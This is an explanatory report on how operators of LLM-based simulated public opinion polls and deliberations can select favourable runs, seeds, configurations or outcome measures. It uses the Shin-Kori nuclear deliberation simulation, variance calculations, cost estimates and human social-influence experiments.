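# Run selection and seed shopping in stochastic simulations of public opinion

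## How a simulated public deliberation works and where chance enters

A simulated public deliberation is a computer experiment in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, plays many citizens who read about a public question, discuss it in small groups and answer a survey. It imitates a deliberative poll, in which organisers recruit ordinary people, survey them, give them balanced information and time to talk, and survey them again. A simpler version skips the discussion and has the model fill in questionnaires. In both versions, the model receives a description of each citizen, called a persona, and an instruction to answer as that citizen. The answers it generates by playing many personas form a silicon sample, which takes the place of a sample of human respondents.

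Chance affects both forms, so two runs of the same program may place the citizens in different groups, have them use different words, and produce different final percentages. The operator, the person or body that runs the simulation and reports its result, can therefore run it many times and publish the run with the result they prefer. Run selection means executing several runs and reporting only some of them because of their results.

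### Who uses simulated respondents

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, a sceptic, told his students that there were several well-funded startups and hundreds of research papers on silicon sampling by October 2026 (Recht, 2026). *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, a New York Times essay by Recht and Leif Weatherby reprinted in The Straits Times, lists some of the customers. Gallup has joined with a startup, Simile, to create 1,000 "digital twins" of respondents, Ipsos is working with Stanford University on something similar, and the pharmacy chain CVS uses Simile to answer questions about its customers.

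Simulated respondents have also entered politics. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes a British firm, Prime Radiant, that is building them to help canvassers in a mayoral election, and cites a Spectator report that a Downing Street chief of staff had experimented with synthetic voters. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), written ahead of the American midterms, examines whether silicon samples can mimic the respondents of pre-election polls. Some researchers want to limit the practice. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), would let a party use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but not to decide whether to enter an alliance.

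### One deliberation, step by step

In 2017 a South Korean citizen panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) simulated this deliberation with language models.

The researchers built the personas from the records of the real poll's first survey, which the committee behind the poll had released. They sampled 498 records so that the mix of opinion, sex and age matched the panel's, and turned each into a single line giving a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Every simulated citizen then answered a private survey with two options, resume or halt, read a short summary of each side's case, and answered again.

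The 498 citizens then deliberated in 83 rooms of six. A room is a small group of simulated citizens who deliberate together within a run. In each of three rounds, every citizen spoke once, in two to four sentences. The same model wrote the turns for all six citizens. For each turn, the program sent the model one persona, the summaries and the transcript so far, then added the reply to the transcript for the next speaker. After each round, the citizens took the private survey again, and their answers never entered the conversation.

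One headline number summarizes all of this, the share choosing "resume" among those who chose a side. A run is one complete execution of the simulation, from the first persona to that number.

Support for resuming in the real panel was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after participants studied the materials and 59.2% at the end. The simulated panels finished between 31% and 49%, depending on the model, so all six produced a majority for the opposite side from the real panel. Jang and colleagues published all of these results, which shows that an operator can report a simulation with complete honesty and still misrepresent the public. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) put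 526 personas through a deliberative-polling test, and none of five leading models revised its answers as the human participants had. Safeguards against run selection do not address errors of this sort.

### Where chance enters

A simulation of the Shin-Kori size leaves a good deal to the draw.

| What chance decides | How often in one run |
|---|---|
| Which survey records become personas | 498 records |
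| Who sits with whom | one division of 498 citizens into 83 rooms |
| Which side's summary comes first | once per citizen |
| Which answer option comes first | once per citizen |
| Who speaks when | 249 speaking orders, one per room and round, each out of 720 possible |
| Which words the model produces | 1,494 speeches, word by word |

These sources of chance probably do not matter equally. In a companion set of policy debates, Jang and colleagues reran the rooms with each citizen seeing only its own earlier turns. In five of six models, the average outcome was nearly the same as before. Who else is in the room and the order in which they speak may therefore matter less than one would guess, although an average over many rooms can hide differences between single runs.

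The last row of the table depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate word and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that at $T=1$ three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At $T=0.5$ the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at $T=2$ about 47%, 33% and 19%. At $T=0$ the formula is undefined, so the software takes the top-scoring word. Jang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the surveys and 1 for the speeches. One different word early in a transcript can change everything after it, because the model generates each later speaker's turn from that transcript.

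Setting the temperature to zero throughout does not remove chance. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes a study that used this setting with groups of five simulated citizens, who talked for two rounds and took a survey before and after. The speaking order was still random, and the design called for five runs of every combination of model, topic and prompt, 1,980 runs in all.

A computer makes its random choices with a random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Seed 7 gives the same shuffles every time, and seed 8 gives an unrelated set. However, a language model on a remote service may produce different words even under the same seed. The configuration is everything else the operator chooses: model, prompts, personas, settings, procedure and scoring.

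Readers judging a result can question the configuration, for instance by asking whether six citizens to a room is too few. They have no such grounds for preferring seed 8 to seed 7, so an odd choice of seed doesn't stand out.

### Seeds, configurations and outcome measures

Seed shopping is run selection in which the operator varies only the seed until a favourable result appears. Suppose an operator wants to announce a majority for resuming construction, but the configuration averages 49.1% over all seeds, which is the share one of the six models finished with. Suppose also, for illustration, that chance moves the share in a single room with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the rooms vary independently. The average over 83 rooms then has a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{83}$, or about 2.2 points, and roughly one seed in three gives a result above 50%. An operator who tries three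 seeds has about a 70% chance of getting at least one majority. With one room instead of 83, the standard deviation of the result would be the full 20 points.

Configuration shopping means varying the configuration until a favourable result appears, then reporting that result. A small change can be enough, as the Shin-Kori study shows. In one condition, Jang and colleagues added one line to the prompt for each citizen's first speech, stating which side the real respondent had taken in the first survey. With that line, five of the six models moved from a majority for halting to a majority for resuming. In one of them, support for resuming rose from 36.9% to 51.8%.

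An operator could defend including the line, since it keeps the simulated citizens close to the opinions on record, or omitting it so that they can follow the argument. Jang and colleagues printed both sets of figures. If they had wanted a particular answer, they could have printed only the set that gave it and described that prompt in full, and no reader would have found anything wrong. The psychologist Jamie Cummins also found that a few analytic decisions can dramatically change how well a silicon sample matches human data, according to Futurism's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), who advocate the method, warn in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that small changes in prompt wording can produce large changes in output.

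An operator can also choose the outcome measure after the run, which requires only one run. In the Shin-Kori exercise with the model GPT-6-luna, 69.5% of simulated citizens favored resuming at the start, 63.3% after the summaries and 45.0% after the debate. A press release could truthfully report either that 63% wanted to resume after reading both sides or that 55% wanted to halt after deliberating. Because both results come from the same run, a complete count of runs would not reveal the choice.

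In the study Flechtner describes, the simulated groups also came close to a human deliberative poll on one measure but not on another. They averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated score for the quality of discussion, compared with 2.98 for the human poll, but their starting diversity of views was about a third of the human level. Flechtner reports both results, but an operator with a product to sell might well report only the first.

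An operator can select a run without meaning to cheat. Operators rerun simulations while they fix bugs and adjust prompts and settings. A strange result looks like a bug, so they make more repairs, but they may stop when a run gives the result they expected. They have then selected that run by its result, perhaps without noticing.

### Why selection is easier than with human polls

Pollsters had enough discretion for configuration shopping long before language models. In The Straits Times, Weatherby and Recht recall a 2016 experiment in which Nate Cohn of The New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data. The pollsters' results spanned five points because they weighted the respondents differently.

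Deliberations with human participants cannot be rerun as easily as a simulation, which only needs a new seed. A second human sample means recruiting people, paying for the sample and waiting all over again. The same panel of several hundred people cannot repeat a three-day deliberation from the same starting point, because they remember the first one.

A simulated deliberation can be repeated many times at little cost. Leike (2023), in *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, the Korean translation of an essay on giving AI systems society's values, estimated that a reasonably representative human panel would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take weeks or months. He expected a simulated panel to finish in hours or minutes. He also estimated that a language model in early 2023 cost about a 200th as much as a fast typist on the American minimum wage, so one dollar bought tens of hours of simulated discussion.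 At such prices, an operator can easily afford a hundred extra runs. An outsider would not come across any trace of them, because no interviewer or respondent was there and the operator can delete the files.

### The Axios and Aaru episode

Simulated opinion results already reach the public, sometimes without a label. In March 2026, a maternal health story on the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a New York startup that simulates populations with AI personas. According to Key, Axios did not at first disclose that the survey was a simulation. It later added an editor's note, quoted by Futurism, identifying Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm".

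Nobody alleged run selection in this case, and there is no evidence that Aaru made several runs and picked one. But a newsroom reported a simulated percentage as an ordinary poll finding, and readers who did not know that the respondents were artificial had no reason to ask how many times the simulation had been run.

### When no human result exists

Some simulations can eventually be checked against real results. On the eve of the 2024 presidential election, Aaru's simulation had Kamala Harris winning narrowly, but she lost. The Shin-Kori simulations can be compared with the real panel's result of 59.2%. An operator who selects a favourable run in such cases risks embarrassment if it proves wrong.

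Many proposed uses carry no such risk. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) suggests that language models could answer questions that no survey has asked and fill in for groups missing from a deliberation. People could in principle answer those questions later.

No poll can supply the right answer for one family of proposals, which includes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that, roughly, an extremely advanced AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast and had better self-control. No group of people has ever been in that position, so there is no such group to poll.

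Leike, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, presented simulated deliberation as a concrete step towards that ideal. He would record people deliberating on questions of value, train a model to imitate them given their backgrounds, and use it to simulate panels on new questions. The proposal is more modest than the ideal because it aims at the values people hold now, leaves important decisions to humans, and calls for regular checks against real participants. Leike thought agreement with real panels came closest to the measure he cared about most, but noted that it was the most expensive to obtain.

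He also noted that much depends on how the operator combines the simulated views into a decision, and he recommended rerunning the deliberation with other participants and voting methods to see whether the answer holds. An operator could do those reruns and publish only one. If the question is what people would conclude after long reflection, no later vote or panel would contradict the published result.

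## Measuring how much the result changes from run to run

The effect of chance varies between models, and even between questions put to the same model, so an operator has to measure it. The usual method is a pilot, a series of runs with the same configuration and different seeds. If the results lie within a point of each other, an operator who reruns the simulation has little to choose from. Readers can learn little about what the configuration normally produces from one published run if the results lie ten points apart.

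### Running the pilot

The operator writes down the configuration and the headline number, lists the seeds, runs the simulation once with each seed and keeps every result. The mean of the results estimates what the configuration produces on average. The standard deviation is the typical distance between a single run's result and that mean. If the results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

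The standard deviation across runs depends on what the seed controls. If the seed affects only seating, speaking order and wording, every run has the same simulated citizens. If it also picks the survey records that become personas, each run has different citizens, and the standard deviation is usually larger because it includes variation from that sampling. A report of the pilot should therefore state which of these the seed changed.

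A handful of runs gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If a pilot of five runs finds a standard deviation of 4.2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 2.5 to 12 points. If 30 runs give the same figure, the interval is about 3.3 to 5.6 points.

Running a simulated questionnaire 30 times costs little. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to generate 30 simulated counterparts for each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents. They put the total cost at about $604 when they sent the questions in small batches and $302 when they sent them all at once, or about $20 and $10 for each full set of 2,012. Simulating a deliberation costs more, because the prompt for each speech contains the transcript so far.

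### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictitious, though the sizes match the Shin-Kori simulations. A configuration places 498 simulated citizens in 83 rooms of six, and the main result is the share who support a proposal at the end. Each seed draws new citizens from a large pool. Support averages 48% across all seeds.

Suppose first that the citizens answer independently, so that one citizen's answer gives no clue to another's. Count support as 1 and opposition as 0. The standard deviation of a single answer is then

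$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)} = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.52} \approx 0.50$$

or 50 percentage points. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides this by $\sqrt{n}$. One room of six therefore has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{6}$, about 20 points, and the whole run has one of $50/\sqrt{498}$, about 2.2 points. This is ordinary sampling noise, and it would also make two honest polls of 498 people differ.

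Now suppose that citizens in the same room influence each other. The within-room correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly their answers tend to agree, from 0 when answers are independent to 1 when every room ends unanimous. At $\rho = 0.5$, two citizens from the same room end on the same side about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% if they were independent.

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, shows what this does to the result. The sum of six answers has six individual variances, plus a term $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the 30 ordered pairs of roommates:

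$$6\sigma^2 + 30\rho\sigma^2 = 6\sigma^2(1 + 5\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ the bracket equals 3.5, so the variance is 3.5 times as large as before. The standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3.5}$, or about 1.87, from 2.2 to about 4.2 points. Survey statisticians call the factor of 3.5 a design effect. Here it means that 498 citizens give about as much precision as 142 independent ones.

| | Independent answers | Within-room correlation of 0.5 |
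|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one room | 20 points | 38 points |
| Standard deviation of a whole run | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Average gap between two runs | 2.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Runs that show a majority in favour | just under 1 in 5 | nearly 1 in 3 |

In the last row, discussion has not changed average support, but it has made the minority result much more common. This matters to anyone tempted to rerun the simulation until a majority appears.

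### Separating noise from path dependence

A process is path-dependent if chance events early on affect where it ends. In a simulated room of six citizens, the first two speakers may happen to argue for halting construction, the third may pick up their argument, and by the last round all six may agree to halt it. With a different speaking order, the same citizens might have agreed to resume it.

The worked example suggests a first test, which is to divide the variance between runs by the variance that independent answers would produce. A ratio near 1 is consistent with sampling noise, while a ratio of 3.5 implies a within-room correlation of 0.5. A similar check needs only a single run. If the answers are independent, the final shares in the run's 83 rooms should have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

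A high ratio doesn't prove that early speakers swayed the rooms, because an operator who seats people by party will get rooms that differ sharply under every seed. The operator can rule this out by rerunning each room with the same six citizens. If the room is path-dependent, they tend to change sides together from run to run, whereas if they are merely wavering, one person's change doesn't help predict a neighbour's.

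The operator can then look for the point at which a group's outcome becomes settled. One way is to copy the transcript after the first round and continue it several times under different seeds. If continuations of the same opening end alike, while different openings lead to different endings, the first round determined the outcome. The operator can also run a control in which each citizen speaks as often as before but never sees what the others wrote. Any variation that remains in the control must come from something other than the exchange of views.

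Plotting the results before averaging them can also show whether the average is misleading. In rooms that tip, the final counts cluster at zero and six supporters, so an average of three describes hardly any actual room. Nagel gave an early warning about this in traffic planning. *Experiences with iterated traffic microsimulations in Dallas* simulated about 300,000 morning trips through part of the city, and two runs that differed only in their seed produced very different traffic patterns at 9:30 am. Nagel concluded that such a simulation can at best return a distribution of answers, and that the mean can mislead when the distribution has two peaks. The peaks largely average out over 83 separate rooms, but they remain when there is only one room or one conversation that everybody joins.

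### How much simulated deliberations vary

Jang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. Besides the Shin-Kori poll, they tested six models with 640 personas on eight Korean policy questions, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate. Most of the debate rooms had three citizens on each side.

They compared the debates with two controls. One was the rerun in which citizens saw only their own earlier turns, which they call a sealed monologue. The other was a re-ask, in which citizens took the same survey again without speaking first. Re-asking changed between 5% and 30% of answers, depending on the model, even at temperature zero.

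Such changes in individual answers largely cancel out in the overall share. If a share $c$ of answers differs between two askings, and citizens change their answers independently, the standard deviation of the overall share is $\sqrt{c/2n}$. For 498 citizens, that is 0.7 percentage points if 5% of answers differ and 1.7 if 30% do. The Shin-Kori results allow a check of this, because Jang and colleagues repeated the survey before each version of the discussion.

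| Model | Support for resuming in three runs of the first survey (%) | After the debate (%) | After the sealed monologue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0, 46.0, 48.2 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5, 73.9, 73.1 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2, 44.2, 44.0 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7, 30.5, 29.6 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4, 51.2, 51.6 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0, 89.4, 88.0 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

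For five of the models, the share moved by about two points or less between the three surveys, roughly as the formula predicts. For GPT-6-luna, it moved by 4.4 points. GPT-6-luna's simulated citizens may have had weak views, since 67% of them reserved judgment when Jang and colleagues gave them that option. But 46% of Claude-Haiku-5.5's citizens also reserved judgment, and that model's share hardly moved.

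Discussion adds variation in some models. On the policy questions, individual rooms often ended differently in debate and monologue, even where the averages nearly matched. To see whether this was more than noise, Jang and colleagues ran the monologues a second time and compared each room's debate-monologue gap with the gap between its two monologues. The debate-monologue gap was larger by between 0.2 and 0.6 citizens per room of six, and the excess was statistically distinguishable from zero in five of the six models. For GPT-6-sol the excess was 0.32 citizens, mostly from the only question on which its personas were fairly evenly divided, whether to address environmental problems with penalties or voluntary efforts.

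This is indirect evidence of path dependence because it compares a debate with a monologue. Hearing other people could shift a room in the same direction every time, which would produce an excess even if chance played no role. Comparing two debates in the same room would settle whether chance plays a role.

Jang and colleagues computed the published confidence intervals for Shin-Kori by resampling whole rooms, so the intervals widen when roommates end up on the same side. A rough calculation from these intervals, which subtracts the uncertainty in the human panel's own result, gives a within-room correlation after the debate of about 0.3 for Claude-Haiku-5.5, about 0.1 for DeepSeek-V4.1 and GPT-6-luna, and none for the other three models. It gives none for any model after the sealed monologues. The three models with a correlation also had the largest excess in the policy debates, which makes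 the pattern more likely to be real.

If these estimates are right, the final Shin-Kori share would vary from one set of rooms to another with a standard deviation between 1.4 and 3.5 points. The correlation of 0.5 in the worked example is therefore pessimistic for this kind of debate. The estimates also show why a pilot has to include the discussion, since Claude-Haiku-5.5 had the steadiest first survey of the six models but apparently the most variable debate.

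### Two steadier simulations

Few other studies of interacting agents allow such a comparison, because nearly all of them report a single run, as Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They simulated a month on the technology section of Voat, a forum similar to Reddit, and compared 30 runs of the simulation with 30 real months.

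The simulated months varied much less than real ones. The published intervals imply that the numbers of posts and comments each varied between runs by about 5% of their mean, compared with about 26% for posts and 36% for comments between real months. Some of this difference is expected, because the news changes from month to month and a real forum grows and shrinks, while every run started with 50 agents and the same catalogue of links. The design probably also dampened any cascades, because the agents had no memory of their own and the program showed them at most three earlier items when they opened a thread.

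Results varied even less in *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026), where the simulated respondents did not interact. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers who had answered a long-running business survey and rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They requested each of 6,075 forecasts three times with an identical prompt. About 96% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the survey responses being imitated, and about 4% from repetition. Repeated scores for the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 2.2 points. If this variation is independent across forecasts, the average over all 6,075 would move by less than a tenth of a point from run to run.

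The 96% depends on how much the forecasts differ from one another. They covered 2002 to 2025, a period with booms and recessions, so the scores were more spread out and the same amount of random variation looked small by comparison. Most prompts also contained the person's own earlier answers, which left the model less to guess. An operator can't assume that answers to a new question, put to personas with no history, will be as stable.

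Graham and colleagues warn that their figure covers only repetitions within one set of runs. The same prompts will probably give different numbers at a later date, because "gpt-5.4" is a label and the vendor can change the model behind it without notice. A pilot spread over several months would mix the effect of such changes with the effect of the seed. The researchers avoided this problem in a second version of the study by using Gemma 4, which they hosted themselves and whose weights stay fixed.

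### Groups of people can tip too

Not all variation between runs is a defect of the simulation, because human opinion can also depend on chance events early on. Researchers can normally observe only one course of history, so sociologists have created parallel groups that start out the same and cannot see each other.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some participants chose without any information about others. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds.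 This measure works equally well for pairs of simulation runs.

A song's success varied more across these worlds than across random halves of the group that chose independently. The gap grew when the researchers sorted the songs by popularity, which made other people's choices more noticeable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a very different pool of participants. In another experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed 12,207 people a popularity ranking that they had secretly reversed. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

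Political opinions can behave the same way. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans for two experiments with ten worlds each. In eight worlds of each experiment, participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, while in the other two they could not.

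On 13 of the 20 issues in the first experiment, the party more likely to agree with the statement was not the same in every world. Between any two worlds with social influence, the parties switched sides about half the time, as often as expected by chance. The answers of the first ten people predicted the later split between the parties fairly well (correlation 0.67), while the split among people who answered without social influence predicted it poorly (0.18).

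These results apply most directly to new questions. Macy and colleagues chose unfamiliar issues so that existing opinions would not interfere, and they measured differences between parties, which can reverse while overall support stays the same. Nuclear power in South Korea was an old controversy, and opinion on the real Shin-Kori panel hardly changed during its three days of deliberation. But the participants in both experiments never talked to each other, and Macy and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in a chat room.

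The Shin-Kori panel's 59.2% is a single result, and nobody knows how a second panel would have voted. Sampling noise alone gives a panel of 471 people a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and any path dependence would add to that. A good simulation of such a panel should therefore vary somewhat from seed to seed rather than always give 59.2%.

### When low variation is a bad sign

A pilot with almost no variation between runs may only show that the simulated citizens give similar answers. The formula for sampling noise includes the term $p(1-p)$, which is largest when opinion is evenly split and shrinks towards zero as opinion becomes unanimous. A model that gives nearly every persona the same answer will therefore give nearly the same headline number in every run.

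This happened on several of the Korean policy questions. Asked about housing support for families, 98% of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred looser income limits on home loans to special provisions for families with children, compared with 53% of human respondents. With 640 personas, a share of 98% implies a sampling deviation of at most about half a point, but the result was 45 points away from the human share. On the original questionnaire, personas with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, while two people who matched on these traits did so 4% to 8% of the time.

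Discussion does not necessarily restore the missing variety. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended close together whether they had started unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other, or evenly split. They ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey. This is close to the opposite of path dependence, because the model's own leaning determines the outcome and the opening speeches have little chance of changing it.

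Simulated citizens may also be too hard for other participants to persuade. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol's Shin-Kori citizens an argument against their current view. When the argument had no named source, 75% changed sides, but only 18% did when the prompt attributed the same argument to another participant in the group. An early speaker would have trouble swaying a group of such citizens, whether or not the same speaker could sway a group of people. In one of the social-network simulations reviewed in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), agents had the opposite fault and conformed more readily than people do.

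Wu and colleagues attribute the uniformity to training. A language model learns to predict likely text, which favours common opinions over rare ones, so it tends to play an "average persona" whatever description it receives. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4 played a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. It reproduced the numbers that people choose most often but produced far fewer of the less common ones. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, 14 compared their results with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found less spread than in the human data.

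They argue that groups of similar agents tend to settle into predictable outcomes, but this is only partly true of one of their examples, the voter model, in which each agent repeatedly copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Mathematicians can calculate how quickly such a group reaches agreement, but chance still determines which side it agrees on. Sharing an opinion makes runs more alike, while sharing a habit of copying can make them differ more. Low variation between runs is therefore a sign that agents share opinions, but high variation does not prove that the agents are realistically diverse.

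An operator needs human answers, at least to related questions, to tell whether simulated answers vary little because public opinion is settled or because the model is too uniform. The comparison should cover the spread of individual answers as well as their average. Lam and colleagues found that their Singaporean sample reproduced average opinions moderately well but understated how much people differed. In the study of financial officers, the simulated scores within a quarter had about 75% of the spread of the real ones.

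That last figure combines two groups with very different spreads. The spread was 90% of the human level for officers whose earlier answers appeared in the prompt, but 26% for first-time respondents, who were described to the model only by their company and position. Many simulated publics resemble the second group, because their personas consist of a few demographic facts. A pilot on such personas could find very little variation between seeds, but that would not be grounds for saying that the public agrees.

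## What reporting the best of many runs does to a result

The standard deviation between runs determines how much an operator can gain by repeating a simulation and reporting the best run. In the fictitious configuration from the worked example, with rounded figures, support for the proposal averages 48% over all seeds, the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, and the results roughly follow a bell curve.

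### The chance of finding a favourable run

To show a majority, a run has to come out more than 2 points above the average. That is half a standard deviation, and 31% of runs get that far. Let $p$ be the share of runs that the operator would call favourable. Runs with different seeds are independent, so $n$ runs are all unfavourable with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one favourable run is

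$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.31$, the probability of getting at least one majority for the proposal is 84% in five runs and about 97% in ten. Most runs produce no such majority, yet an operator who wants one will almost always have it by the tenth run.

A more impressive result takes longer. Only 4% of runs show support of 55% or more. Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of runs needed to reach a chosen probability $P$ of success:

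$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If each run has probability $p = 0.04$ of success, an operator needs about 74 runs to have probability $P = 0.95$ of at least one success. An operator who stops at the first success needs $1/p$ runs on average, or 25. Getting a result of 60% with the same 95% probability would take about 2,200 runs.

An operator who would be happy with any of several headlines is more likely to get one. Suppose the simulated citizens answer five unrelated questions, and the operator will publicise whichever one comes out at least 7 points above its average. Ten runs produce such a result 87% of the time, compared with 34% if there is only one question.

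### How far the best run lies from the average

The expected best of $n$ results from a bell curve rises with $n$, but more and more slowly.

| Number of runs | Expected distance of the best run from the mean | Expected highest result | Expected lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 54% | 42% |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations | 58% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | 61% | 35% |

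Two opposing campaigns could each run this configuration 100 times, and one could report 58% support and the other 38% without either altering any answers. If they hosted the model themselves and published their seeds, anyone could reproduce both figures exactly.

A margin of error doesn't help the reader. The correct 95% margin for one run is 1.96 standard deviations, or about 8 points either way. The resulting interval misses the configuration's true average 5% of the time for a run that nobody selected, but 92% of the time for the highest of 100 runs. A typical best result of 58% has an interval of about 50% to 66%, which excludes the true average of 48% and seems to confirm the majority.

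If the operator had averaged the same 100 runs instead of selecting one to report, the estimate would have been very precise. The standard deviation of their mean is $4/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.4 points.

### Larger simulations and the choice of configuration

The standard deviation between runs shrinks with the square root of the number of rooms, so four times as many rooms halve it.

| Rooms | Citizens | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that show a majority | Expected best of 100 runs |
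|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 498 | 4 points | 31% | 58.0% |
| 332 | 1,992 | 2 points | 16% | 53.0% |
| 1,328 | 7,968 | 1 point | 2% | 50.5% |
| 8,300 | 49,800 | 0.4 points | 1 in 3.5 million | 49.0% |

With 8,300 rooms, the operator would need about ten million runs for a 95% chance of a majority. Each run would also take 100 times as much computation as before.

This protection depends on the rooms being independent. If all the citizens join one conversation, adding more of them may not reduce the variation at all, because that conversation can still swing to either side. Adding rooms also does not cancel out the effect of a random choice that applies to all of them, such as a single draw per run that decides which side's summary everybody reads first.

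Size gives no such protection against configuration shopping. A run's result is the sum of two parts,

$$\text{result} = \mu_c + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average that configuration $c$ produces over all seeds and $\varepsilon$ is the chance deviation under one seed. More rooms shrink $\varepsilon$ and leave $\mu_c$ alone. A Shin-Kori simulation 100 times as large would have measured the 15-point effect of the added prompt line more exactly, and the operator could still have picked either figure.

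Suppose the averages of all defensible configurations are spread around 48% with a standard deviation of 5 points. An operator who tries ten configurations, with one seed each, can expect a best result of about 58% with 83 rooms and 56% with 8,300. If the operator changes only the seed, the expected best of ten is 54% with 83 rooms and less than 49% with 8,300. A very large simulation therefore makes it hard to shop for seeds, but its small margin of error may make the result of a shopped configuration seem more reliable than it is.

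### What a hundred runs cost

Vendors charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate prices for the text the model receives and the text it generates. A rough estimate for a deliberation the size of Shin-Kori assumes that each speech is 100 tokens long and that the instructions, persona and summaries take up 600. The model must also receive the growing transcript again for every speech and for the survey after each round. One run uses about 5.3 million tokens of input and 0.17 million of output.

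OpenAI lists three GPT-6 models at very different prices, and Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of one of the strongest models on the market.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | One run | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.61 | about $60 |
| GPT-6-sol | $2 and $10 | $12 | about $1,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $49 | about $4,900 |
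| GPT-6-astra | $10 and $50 | $61 | about $6,100 |

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two. A model that reasons at length before each answer costs more because it produces more output. But OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6-astra for jobs submitted in batches, and Anthropic charges $0.20 instead of $8 per million tokens for input stored from an earlier request.

With GPT-6-luna, the 74 runs that almost guarantee a result of 55% would cost about $45. An operator who stopped at the first such result would spend $15 on average. The cost might discourage someone from running the most expensive model 1,000 times, but it won't stop anyone from choosing the best of ten runs.

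### Selecting a run without meaning to

Restarting runs that seem to have gone wrong can shift a result considerably. Suppose an operator expects a narrow majority, treats any result below 48% as a sign of a bug, restarts with a new seed, and publishes the first result above 48%. The restarts raise the average published figure from 48% to about 51%, and the chance that it shows a majority from 31% to 62%.

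The operator may well have found a real fault each time. A set of 1,494 speeches nearly always contains something odd, such as a citizen who argues for the wrong side or answers in the wrong language. An operator who reads the logs only after a disappointing result will find faults only in disappointing runs.

Stopping once the answer looks right, which statisticians call optional stopping, has a similar effect, even if the operator includes every run in the reported average. *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Kook and Reeve, 2023) describes it among researchers who use simulations to compare statistical methods. They start with a few repetitions and add more until their preferred method comes out ahead. In the running example, the average of ten runs is above 50% only 6% of the time. If the operator checks the average after every run and stops as soon as it shows a majority,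 the chance of stopping within ten runs is 46%. Most of that chance comes from the first few runs, when the average is still volatile.

A trial run can also become the published one. The operator starts it to check that the program works, likes the result, and sees no reason to run another. If the result had been dull, the run would have remained a test. Nagy, Hergert and colleagues (2025), in *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology*, list a similar practice, in which researchers add pilot data to the main study if the pilot supported the hypothesis.

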